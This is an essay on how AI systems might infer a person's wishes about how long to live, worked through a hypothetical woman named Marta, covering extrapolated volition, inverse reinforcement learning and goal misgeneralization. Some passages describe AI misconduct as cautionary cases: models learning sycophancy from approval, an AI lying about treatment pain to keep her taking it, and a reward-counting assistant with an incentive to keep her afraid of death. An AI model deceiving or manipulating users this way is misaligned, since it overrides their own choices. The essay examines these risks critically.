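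Sobel also feared that an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that an ordinary person was better off dead. After a thousand wonderful years, Marta's adviser might find her eighty-sixth year pitifully limited and tell her to refuse the treatment. That advice would reflect the contrast between their lives rather than how good that year would be for her.

Crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament of simulated Martas, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, who vote and trade with each other. This combines their views without requiring anyone to live every life or undergo amnesia, though it may not solve the problem of advisers who look down on ordinary lives. They also acknowledge that if most possible lives drove a person mad, a randomly chosen parliament could produce a "vote by the mad".

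The choice of who sits in the parliament could also settle the question in advance. If Marta had one seat for every age from 70 to 1,000, there would be 931 members. The 900 members over a hundred would hold about 97 percent of the votes, and they would exist only if she kept taking the treatment. Giving seats only to the ages she has already reached would favor the opposite outlook.

A parliament of different people raises a further problem, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 note to the Arbital article, crediting Thomas Cederborg. In one version of the scheme, if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. If 99 percent of members would create something worth 1 to everyone else, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100, the average result of a random choice is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The cruel 1 percent could demand all the world's resources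 in return for not creating hell, and the others would do no worse by agreeing.

### Whether to listen to the adviser

Connie Rosati, who gave ideal adviser theories their name, argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. In a review of her 1995 paper, Norlin (1995) explains that an adviser who fully understood a person's options might need emotional capacities that the person lacks. If someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it gives her no reason to order a chocolate pie. Marta could likewise object to an adviser who urged her to live to three hundred for interests that mean nothing to her now. Williams made a similar point about people whose desires are entirely new.

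Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. Anyone can compare licorice and peach ice cream, because eating one does not change their tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathy for others and one of deliberate insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no settled personality from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything about the person's options, and that she might accept one who knew only what the person was capable of knowing.

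David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) quotes Enoch's analogy with a watch. People change a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Marta's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why her present desires need correcting.

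Sobel replies that information shows people what they are choosing. An ice cream taster cleanses her palate between flavors so that other tastes don't affect her judgment. This doesn't require there to be a best flavor independent of her tastes. Enoch defended his objection in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel gives a good reason to tell Marta what life at three hundred would be like, but it doesn't obviously justify making her braver or more curious. Those changes would alter the person judging that life as well as help her judge it clearly. CEV includes them because people want to be better than they are, so it depends on the further assumption that Marta's wish to change should take priority over the desires she would lose.

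Yudkowsky made a related distinction between values and beliefs in a comment on crazy88's post. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, an AI can keep his values, replace his mistaken beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and work out that he wants water. This is harder in practice because human minds don't keep values neatly apart from beliefs. When Marta says that a hundred years would be enough, she may be predicting her health, expressing an ideal of a complete life, or doing both without distinguishing them.

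### When small errors grow

In the essay with the egoist novel, Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version of him wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that he cannot understand, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. On the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about value to check it against.

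He concludes that people cannot leave all such choices to the selves they might become, and must partly create their own values. Possible selves can still be useful advisers, especially when nearly all of them agree. None of Marta's plausible future selves would want her to spend a century in agony, so an AI could rule that out without identifying her one true ideal self. But if they disagreed about whether she should live three hundred healthy years, she would have to decide which of them to trust.

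A long extrapolation can also magnify errors that hardly matter at the start. Suppose that one more year is worth 0.86 to Marta at seventy and 0.82 at ninety, and that its value keeps falling at the same rate. It reaches zero when she is 500. If an AI overestimates the value at ninety by 0.02, it will predict that the value reaches zero at 930. If it overestimates by 0.04, it will predict that the value never falls at all. Neither error would change its conclusion that she wants to live another year now.

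In another essay, Carlsmith discusses the general worry that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but differ greatly once something powerful pushes each to its extreme. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. Passengers can take either of two lines between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but farther on, one goes to Richmond and the other goes in the opposite direction to Warm Springs. Most moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but people with unlimited power would build very different worlds depending on which theory they followed.

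People usually raise this worry about AI systems with slightly wrong goals. Carlsmith points out that it may also apply to humans, whose values differ and contain conflicts that they could resolve in many ways. If tiny differences always ruined everything, each person would have to fear everyone else's reflective preferences, and even their own after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion and expects that many people would create good futures. But he notes that those who are optimistic about people agreeing on reflection rely on an empirical claim they have not yet defended.

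Yudkowsky's proposal has some protection against this. He guessed that people would want CEV to give humanity "emergency first aid" rather than optimize every detail of the future. He also wanted a young AI to stop and call a programmer when an extrapolation became too chaotic, rather than guess. If an AI extrapolated Marta's wishes wrongly, it would do much less damage by only keeping her options open than by arranging her life up to the age of 930. These limits make CEV safer, but it might never determine how long she would want to live.

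### What people would want, and what they say they want

The strongest reason to prefer reflective preferences to revealed ones is that people's choices often defeat their own aims, as Fred's would have. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is already a problem for AI systems trained on human approval. Users say they want accurate, honest answers but reward agreement more reliably than correction, so models trained on their approval learn to agree with people who are wrong. Kazeev and Phan also cite research on bias toward immediate rewards, which helps explain why people scroll through videos late at night and regret it.

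A learner that copied choices could misread Marta in the same way. Her fifteen acceptances show what she chooses when the alternative is going without another year, and she might regard some of them as lapses. But her "no" could also be a lapse, since she gives up nothing by saying it. An advantage of using reflective preferences is that neither her behavior nor her words automatically takes priority.

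Yudkowsky himself gave a good reason to respect what people say now. He wrote that among humans, if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles it, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to interfere in someone else's life for that person's own good. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested.

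Yudkowsky thought that different precautions applied to a very powerful AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him but then granted it, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. Better prediction would also remove one reason humans have for not interfering with each other. But the AI's builders might still be tempted to interfere, as other people are, and predicting that Marta would consent is different from getting her consent.

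Yudkowsky also doubted that people today should have a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, in some cases because it had abolished slavery. People today might be just as wrong to recoil from a society in which everyone lived for a thousand years. For this reason, he was unsure whether a "Last Judge" should be able to review the result of CEV and reject it before the AI acted.

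This is a good reply to someone who wants to stop other people from living longer, but it is much weaker against Marta, who is refusing only for herself. Her answers can also test the AI's short-distance extrapolation. If the AI predicts that she will change her mind once she understands that she would stay healthy, someone can explain this and ask her again. If she still refuses, the prediction was wrong. A prediction about what she would think after fifty years of reflection can't be tested this way, so the AI would have the least evidence when it claimed to know her wishes better than she did.

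Kazeev and Phan keep the idea of aiming at what people aspire to, but add fixed constraints. In their proposal, an AI should pursue competence, which means solving the user's problem, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can refuse a request when it has no acceptable way to help. They accept that CEV needs accuracy and competence, since an AI can't predict what people would think if they knew more unless it knows more itself. Their main disagreement with CEV is about honesty. An AI following CEV would deceive people if their idealized selves would approve of a kind deception, while the AI Kazeev and Phan propose would stay honest even then.

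An AI could easily end up deceiving Marta. Kazeev and Phan note that exaggerated confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to keep taking it. Suppose an AI predicts that she will stop treatment at a hundred and that a wiser Marta would have wanted to continue. It could tell her, falsely, that stopping would be painful, and she might thank it two centuries later. Their constraints would forbid the lie, and so protect her, whether or not the AI was right about her.

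Critics may object that the constraints reflect a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defense comes from within a tradition, but reply that each constraint is judged by a standard outside people's preferences. Accuracy, for example, depends on the facts, and honesty on whether the system's statements match what it represents as true. No such standard sets the right length for a life. Under their test, Marta's choice would therefore count as a legitimate difference in values, to which an AI should adapt.

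Kazeev and Phan would judge an AI's competence by whether its advice achieves the user's goal, but Marta has one goal on her birthdays and seems to have another when her friend asks about living forever. An accurate, honest and lawful AI could still fail to identify which goal it should help her achieve.

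## A learner that sees only daily choices

Coherent extrapolated volition requires an AI with a detailed model of each person's mind. A much simpler learner would have only a record of what people chose. Suppose Marta's clinic had offered her a pill every morning from her fiftieth birthday, instead of a treatment every birthday from her seventieth. Each pill gives her one more healthy day. She has taken all 10,000 pills offered so far and is now seventy-seven. A system has a record of all these choices, but no record of her saying that living to a hundred or so would suit her.

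### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated the days like tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and assumed at the start that every bias was equally likely.

For Marta, the bias is the chance *p* that she takes the pill on any given morning. The chance of *n* yeses in a row is then *p*^*n*, and its average over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 1/(*n* + 1). In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* yeses in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that her next *m* choices are all yes, given that the first *n* were:

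(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 10,000, the chance that she takes tomorrow's pill is 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999. The chance that she takes the next 10,000 pills, which would bring her to almost 105, is 0.5. The chance that she takes every pill for the next 1,000 years is about 0.027. The fraction approaches 0 as *m* grows, so the chance that she never refuses is 0.

Laplace's rule gives a wish for life one chance in 11 of lasting another 100,000 days, compared with one in 22,000 under a constant daily risk of one in 10,000. The chance is higher because every yes lowers the estimated risk of a no. After *k* yeses, the risk on the next morning is 1/(*k* + 2). These risks shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so an endless run of yeses has probability zero.

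The rule assumes that all mornings are alike, so that Marta is as likely to take the pill at 150 as she was at 50. This matters little for predicting tomorrow, which will probably resemble today, but it makes the figure for the next thousand years almost worthless. Chochinov's patients in Winnipeg had a weaker will to live when they were breathless or depressed, and a system that only counted yeses would not predict such a change.

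### Giving a general law a chance

The zero for "forever" comes from Laplace's starting assumption, not from evidence about Marta. Laplace's rule initially spreads probability evenly over all possible biases, which leaves none for a bias of exactly 1, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Cranefly complained that Harry would have to start from a certainty that no evidence could change. Laplace's rule has the opposite fault, since it gives Harry's conclusion zero probability from the start.

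The British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys thought that this could not be right, because scientists do come to believe general laws. His remedy was to give the law itself some probability at the outset. Here the law is that Marta always takes the pill. If its initial probability is *k*, and the system spreads the rest evenly over the biases as Laplace did, the law's probability after *n* yeses is:

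*k* ÷ (*k* + (1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1))

The next table shows what the system would predict after 10,000 yeses from three different starting points.

| Marta takes the pill | Laplace's rule | Law starts at one in a million | Law starts at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
| For 10,000 more days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| For 1,000 more years | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.990 |
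| Forever | 0 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

The starting points hardly affect the prediction for tomorrow, but they change the answer about forever. In the last column, a system that began with only a 1 percent belief in Harry's step premise ends up 99 percent sure of it, but the calculation considers only that one law. A fair system would also give some initial probability to the law that Marta takes the pill every day until she is 120, and to similar laws for 150 and 200. The 10,000 yeses support each of these laws exactly as strongly as they support Harry's.

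### Three accounts of the same record

Suppose the system considers three accounts of what Marta wants. On the first, more life is always better, and each day adds as much as the last. On the second, more life is better up to 120 years and worse after that. On the third, more life is always better, but its value levels off toward a ceiling. The system initially assigns these accounts probabilities of 10, 30 and 20 percent, and divides the remaining 40 percent among accounts on which she would have refused a pill by now.

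Her record rules out that last group, and the probabilities of the three remaining accounts rise to about 17, 50 and 33 percent. So the record is evidence that more life is always better, but it is equally good evidence for the other two accounts. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two accounts by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. All three predicted that Marta would take every pill, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3 to 2. If the system's designer had started the first account at 30 percent and the second at 10, the system would now favor unlimited life on the same evidence.

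If Marta kept taking the pill for about 15,600 more mornings, she would reach 120, and her next choice would show whether the second account was right. Her daily choices would never distinguish the first account from the third, because under both she would always choose another day. The two accounts differ in how she would treat risk, and taking a free and safe pill involves none. A system could prefer the first account because it is the shortest to write down, as Yudkowsky preferred the shortest rule about what is good, but that preference is a prior.

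The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this matters more for preferences than for physics. It describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No evidence could favor either theory over the other, but this makes no practical difference because they give the same predictions. Similarly, no observed behavior could favor one account of a person's preferences over another that predicts the same behavior, but an AI might act very differently depending on which account it adopted. An AI that adopted the first account of Marta would swap her remaining decades for a 1 percent chance of a million years, while one that adopted the third, with a low enough ceiling, would not.

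### Inferring a reward function from behavior

Engineers have more refined methods than counting yeses. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but nobody knows how to write down the right reward for scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior of a person who can already do the task and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Economists independently developed a very similar method, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travelers trade off distance, traffic, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

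To use the method on Marta, a programmer would describe the situations she can be in, her options in each, and what each option leads to. The programmer would also need a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, and an assumption about how rewards produce choices. A common assumption is that people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The chance of choosing an option is then proportional to exp(*Q*/*σ*), where *Q* is the option's value, including the value of what it leads to, and *σ* is the amount of noise.

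Accidental refusals can give the system slightly more evidence, because a person whose extra days are losing value should make them more often. Suppose Marta compares the value of the next day alone with zero, and at fifty would refuse a pill by accident once in 10,000 mornings. If the value of *L* years levels off as 1 − exp(−*L*/1000), a day at seventy-seven adds 2.7 percent less than a day at fifty, and she should refuse by accident about once in 7,800 mornings. Over the whole record, this predicts 1.1 accidental refusals, compared with 1 if every day adds the same amount. The fact that she never refused would therefore shift the odds between the two accounts by less than 15 percent.

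A more basic difficulty is that choices reveal only differences in value. For each morning, the system could learn at most one number from her behavior, the chance that she takes the pill. A reward function has two, one for taking the pill and one for leaving it. The system would have to find 20,000 unknowns from 10,000 facts. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that a better algorithm would not solve this problem, because different reward functions can produce identical data.

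Economists usually close the gap by assuming the reward for one option in every situation. They might assume that not taking the pill has a reward of 0 every morning. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong rewards can still fit the behavior perfectly. For example, if Marta has gradually become less afraid of dying, a system that assumed the value of dying never changed would mistake this for a loss of interest in life.

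### Using the reward somewhere new

The harm from this ambiguity depends on where the system uses what it has learned. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it is harmless under two standard models of noisy choice, as long as the person's choices fit the model and the environment stays the same. All the reward functions that fit the behavior then rank every possible course of action in the same order. If the consequences of actions or the discount factor change, this is no longer guaranteed.

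A slippery floor illustrates the problem. An agent that tries to step right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right and gives 2 points for each diagonal. Trying to step right earns an average of 1 point under either function, so an observer can't tell from the agent's behavior which one it has. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands directly to the right, the same step earns 1 point under the first function and loses 1 point under the second.

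A change in discounting can cause similar errors. Suppose a person counts next year's rewards at 90 percent of this year's. A bonus of 90 this year and a penalty of 100 next year cancel out, so the system can't tell from her choices whether her reward function contains such a pair. If the system then plans for someone who counts next year at 95 percent, the penalty is worth 95 and the pair becomes a loss of 5. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the loss would be 5,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that the error can be as large as their measure allows, even if the new environment or discount factor differs only slightly.

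An AI that could guarantee Marta a thousand years would change the consequences of her choices far more than drying a floor does. Still, these worst-case results show only that some reward functions that fit her record would lead a system badly astray, not that a sensible program would pick one. Skalse and Abate note that ruling out some reward functions in advance can remove part of the ambiguity. For example, hidden pairs of bonuses and penalties would be impossible if the system considered only functions that reward a single kind of event. But that helps only if Marta's real reward function is one of those left, and she surely cares about more than one kind of event.

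It would be better to watch Marta in different circumstances. For example, the system could compare her choices in a safe city with her choices in a dangerous one. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. But such proofs assume that the observer knows how the person behaves in every situation in the model. Marta has never been three hundred years old, so the system can't observe how she behaves at that age in any environment.

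She may also still be learning what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that allow for human error have generally assumed that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. A woman who discovers at sixty that she likes not having a job, and at seventy-five that she misses her old colleagues, does not fit that assumption. Treating all 10,000 mornings as evidence of one unchanging set of rewards would average together her choices from before and after these discoveries.

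### Telling values from mistakes

So far the system has assumed that Marta chooses roughly what is best by her own lights. If she might be making systematic mistakes, it has to work out both what she wants and how she gets from wanting to choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second part a planner. A planner turns any reward function into behavior, so it includes all of a person's skill, biases and confusion. They point out that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two. At least three explanations therefore fit Marta's record:

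- She values each extra day and chooses well.
- She has no preference either way and takes the pill regardless.
- She hates each extra day and always picks the option she likes least.

Observing her in more environments would not help, because a suitable planner could match her behavior in each of them. If the system can't rule out any of these explanations, then whatever it does, she might have a reward function for which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

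The third explanation sounds absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the first explanation into the third takes only two minus signs, one that reverses Marta's rewards and one that makes her planner seek the worst outcome. The two programs are almost the same length, so a learner can't use simplicity to distinguish what Marta wants from its exact opposite.

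Some of the simplest explanations are useless. One gives a person 1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that always takes the most points available. Marta then never makes a mistake, even if she takes the pill in a panic. A realistic account would be much longer, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that every reasonable account must be longer, and their results depend somewhat on the programming language. But the argument from the two minus signs works in any language that makes reversing something easy.

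People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that they could not have learned these "normative assumptions" from behavior alone. A reply to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes how an AI without them could go wrong. It might correctly work out that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not need it. By the same method, it might decide that people want heroin, since those who try it seek more, and that everyone who has never tried it is making a mistake.

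The system needs an assumption of this kind even if it hears Marta say that a hundred years would be enough, because it cannot tell from her choices and words alone which of the two is the mistake.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong suggests the normative assumption that people's preferences lie in their mental models, meaning what they picture as the better option, even when they act or speak differently. That is a sensible starting point, since people sometimes lie about what they want or fail to act on it. But he adds that each model covers only a small part of the world. Someone deciding whether to invite a friend to a film pictures the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else.

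Armstrong says that people "don't actually have preferences" about situations that nobody has considered. Marta has often pictured next week, and perhaps her hundredth birthday. If she has never pictured her thousandth, she may have no preference about it for the system to find. A method that must return a number for every outcome would then return one that doesn't reflect any preference of hers.

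### Learning why she wants another day

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about solving the value generalization problem. He thinks most human values serve more basic ones, though many researchers see them as a long, messy list. On his view, a system that knew the basic values could work out the rest. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that this person does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy and unhurt.

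De Font-Reaulx's proposal builds on models from cognitive science that explain an action by finding the beliefs and desires most likely to have caused it. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the system's model of Ben already includes his hatred of anchovies, it can infer that he misread the label. De Font-Reaulx would use the same reasoning to infer one value from another. When Miriam gets a flu shot, the system infers that she wants to be vaccinated, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu. It can then predict that she would also want to avoid a coughing colleague. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

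Suppose the system learns that Marta takes the pill mainly because she wants to see her granddaughter Lena, who is eight, finish school in ten years. Seeing this is worth 1,000 to Marta, and the ordinary pleasures of a day are worth 1. With today's pill she has a 90 percent chance of being there, and without it she has none. Under de Font-Reaulx's formula, today's pill is worth 1 for the day itself plus 0.9 × 1,000 for the chance of seeing Lena finish school, or 901.

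The pill will be worth at least that much every morning until Lena finishes school. The next morning, it will be worth 1. Marta will probably still take it, but a bout of pain that she would have endured for Lena's sake might now make her stop. A learner that knew only her choices would have seen her take the pill about 3,650 more times, with no hint of the change, while one that knew her reason could predict the month when it would happen.

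The example also shows why a system should not add up the values of single days. If it added 3,650 pills worth about 900 each, it would get 3.3 million for ten years of Marta's life. But those years are worth only 4,650 to her, with 1,000 coming from seeing Lena finish school and 3,650 from the days themselves. Each pill is worth so much only because missing any one would ruin the plan. Someone can therefore very strongly prefer one more day, every day, and have only a modest preference for a much longer life.

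Knowing her reason would help the system predict choices unlike any in the record. It could predict that she would prefer a single treatment that guaranteed ten years to a pill she might forget to take, and that she would see little point in spending those years in a coma. But her record is consistent with many reasons, and they lead to different predictions about the distant future.

| Why Marta wants another day | Over the next ten years | At three hundred |
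|---|---|---|
| To see Lena finish school | Takes the pill | Has long since lost this reason |
| To see each new generation of her family grow up | Takes the pill | Takes it if there are still children in the family |
| Because she dreads dying | Takes the pill | Takes it if the dread lasts, even if she enjoys nothing |
| Because she enjoys most days | Takes the pill | Takes it if she still enjoys them |

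The system could narrow these down by asking her or by reading her letters, as the patient preference predictor would. It might find that she has several reasons and has never wondered which matters most. Even a complete answer would leave some of the table's conditions open, because people eventually reach something they can give no further reason for. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. If Marta's reasons end with her love for Lena, the system can work out what else she would want for Lena's sake, but not whom she will love in two hundred years.

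The formula takes basic values as given and calculates what follows from them. It doesn't predict whether those values will last or new ones will replace them, which is what Williams and his critics disagree about. It also doesn't determine how the worth of a basic good changes as someone gets more of it. If an ordinary day is worth 1 to Marta now, her hundred-thousandth might still be worth 1, or it might be worth almost nothing.

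The method therefore works better for scorpions than for an extra healthy century. Scorpions would threaten almost anything Marta might care about at age three hundred, whereas the extra century would threaten nothing and might serve many purposes or none.

De Font-Reaulx also leaves open how an AI should treat preferences that rest on false beliefs. He asks whether it should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly think smoking is harmless. Marta may be taking the pill because she believes Lena would be lost without her, when Lena would cope well. The system could predict what Marta will choose given her false belief, or what she would choose if she knew the truth, but it would need a further principle to decide which prediction to act on.

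### How language models extend a preference

Researchers have begun to test whether language models infer the reason behind a choice or copy something that happens to accompany it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practice family medicine. A good assistant would recommend other doctors who explain things well, but a poor one would recommend anyone in family medicine.

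Their experiment deliberately creates such coincidences. A model reads a series of choices in which a user always prefers, say, an AI tool that avoids harm and communicates formally to one that is fair and communicates informally. It then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Picking the first follows the deeper value, while picking the second follows the style. The test used 11 values and 20 superficial preferences, in settings such as healthcare, finance and law. Human volunteers who were told which value a user cared about identified the matching option 91 percent of the time, so the values were easy enough to recognize.

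In 104,725 trials, nine models followed the deeper value only 30 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that random choice would have given. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25 percent, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 percent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The number of examples made almost no difference. The models scored 31 percent with the fewest examples, 30 percent with 20 and 30 percent with 40. Bayes' rule predicts this, because every example fitted the value and the style equally well. The models were in the same position as the system watching Marta, so their leaning toward style must have come from something other than the user's choices. Following the style was a bad guess about what people usually care about, but it wasn't strictly an error, because the examples fitted it too. A designer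 who wanted a better guess would have to change the model's prior assumptions.

The models did well on a different task, in which the researchers told them which values the options stood for. Ashkinaze and colleagues infer that the difficulty lay in identifying the value behind a pattern of choices. This partly supports de Font-Reaulx, since a model can use someone's reason when it is given one, but finding that reason is harder.

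The experiment made values and superficial features coincide perfectly, which rarely happens in real life, and a few exceptions would have given the models something to learn from. The researchers also put the examples in the prompt rather than training the models on them. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models that are now several generations old, so the 30 percent figure is weak evidence of how today's models would score. The finding about the number of examples should remain valid longer, because no model can learn which of two features a user cares about from examples in which the two always coincide.

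*ExpertIVS* (2026) tests whether a model can predict one part of a person's values from the rest. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a profile of each person, covering 12 kinds of values and some demographic facts, and asked it to answer questions about a thirteenth kind as that person would. It was right 57.4 percent of the time, a 5.3 percent improvement on a simpler method. It did better on topics most people agree on, such as ethical values, than on divisive ones, such as economic values.

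That is encouraging for de Font-Reaulx's view that values are coherent, although the gain is small. It is less encouraging about lifespans, because Hornsey's survey showed that people disagree a great deal about them. A model that had learned only the typical preference would be wrong about a large share of people.

Both experiments tested predictions about ordinary choices and opinions. Neither asked a model to predict how someone would value a vastly larger amount of a good from how they valued small amounts. The longevity surveys would make such a test possible. Researchers could show a model what each person said about living to 85 and 100, then have it predict what they said about 150 and forever. Cicirelli's respondents were not very consistent about living forever, which would limit the model's accuracy. Even a model that passed would have predicted only what people in their seventies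 say about being three hundred, which may be quite different from what they would want at that age.

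## What an AI system could do where the evidence runs out

Nobody has ever been three hundred, so an AI system can't check a prediction about what Marta would want at that age. If it had some control over how long she lived, it would still have to choose what to do, because even doing nothing would affect her lifespan. It could extend the simplest pattern in her past choices, or limit itself to the kinds of decision that people have already faced and judged. It could ask her, or wait until she had made up her mind. Or it could keep offering her one more year without ever settling how many there would be.

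The best policy depends on the decision. Marta is eighty-five, and her clinic still offers her the yearly treatment. Suppose she could also take an elixir like Moore's, which would keep her alive forever and has no antidote. She has $1 million in savings, and the system has to set her yearly budget without knowing whether she will live fifteen more years or several hundred.

### Extending the pattern

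In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. For the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a program on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right end, so reaching the coin and reaching the right end earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.1 percent of them, while a character making random moves to the right collected it in 55.5 percent. In one level, the program's character kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind the character.

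Two patterns had always occurred together, and the program extended the wrong one. If an AI system extended the shortest explanation of Marta's choices, that more life is always better, it could make the same mistake and give her the elixir.

More varied experience can help a system tell apart patterns that usually occur together. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the program learned to collect coins wherever they were. This small variation was enough because reaching the coin and reaching the wall become conflicting goals once the coin moves away from the wall. Ordinary lives vary in a similar way, since people lose their reasons to live and sometimes find new ones. A system could learn from this whether the wish for another year usually depends on having such a reason. But it couldn't learn about a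 change of heart that happens only at 200 from people under 120, however varied their lives were.

Armstrong's alternative is concept extrapolation, which Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow setting to a more general one. One of their examples is death. Doctors could once define it as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always came with it. That was no longer true once surgeons could restart a heart, and a police AI with the old definition would have arrested heart transplant surgeons. Similarly, "another year of life" has always meant a year in a life that would end within decades, spent among people born in the same century. At three hundred it might mean neither, and the system would have to work out which parts of the old concept Marta had cared about.

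Armstrong and his coauthors tried this in CoinRun. Their algorithm examined 50 of the new levels, without any information about rewards, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right end. One version of the program cautiously pursued the average of the two goals and collected the coin in 65.4 percent of levels. In another version, a person identified the correct goal from a picture representing each one, and the program collected the coin in 71.7 percent. The first version, without human help, achieved about three-fifths of the second version's improvement over random movement. But the game had only two obvious candidate goals, and the person knew which was right.

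In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong suggests combining candidate accounts of a person's wishes conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of the values they assign. A plan worth 10 on one account of Marta's wishes and 1 on another has a higher average than a plan worth 5 on both, but the second plan has the higher sum of logarithms because 5 × 5 is more than 10 × 1. This protects her from plans that are very good on one account and very bad on another. The method doesn't help if the correct account is missing from the candidates, and Armstrong considers including it one of the bigger challenges. It also works poorly when one account counts as good exactly what another counts as bad.

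A system could also invent endless accounts in which Marta's values suddenly reverse. Armstrong would ignore a reversal that has no explanation and has left no trace in what a person says or does. That is sensible, but it does not justify ignoring the possibility that Marta wants to live to 120 and no longer. She has said that a hundred years or so would suit her, and boredom or the loss of her friends could explain why she would want to stop.

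### Staying within the range people have judged

A system could avoid guessing about Marta's third century by having no role in it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can be good enough for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, because people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, or time against comfort. They don't expect a model of such judgments to work in other contexts. They think it is safer for AI systems to be like tools, which do a limited job, stop when they finish or run out of time, and have no stake in what happens afterward. Such a system could order Marta's treatment and check that it was safe for her without forming a view about her thousandth year. She may not have one either, and a system that supplied one might steer her toward a future she has not chosen.

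A general assistant that stays with her for decades is harder to limit in scope. Suppose its designers give it one point for each birthday on which it provides the extra year she asks for, and it tries to maximize its total. If she stops asking at a hundred, it gets 15 more points, but if she goes on to three hundred, it gets 215, so it has an incentive to keep her afraid of death. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that any system that adds up its rewards across contexts may have an incentive to manipulate which contexts it ends up in, for example by persuading users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

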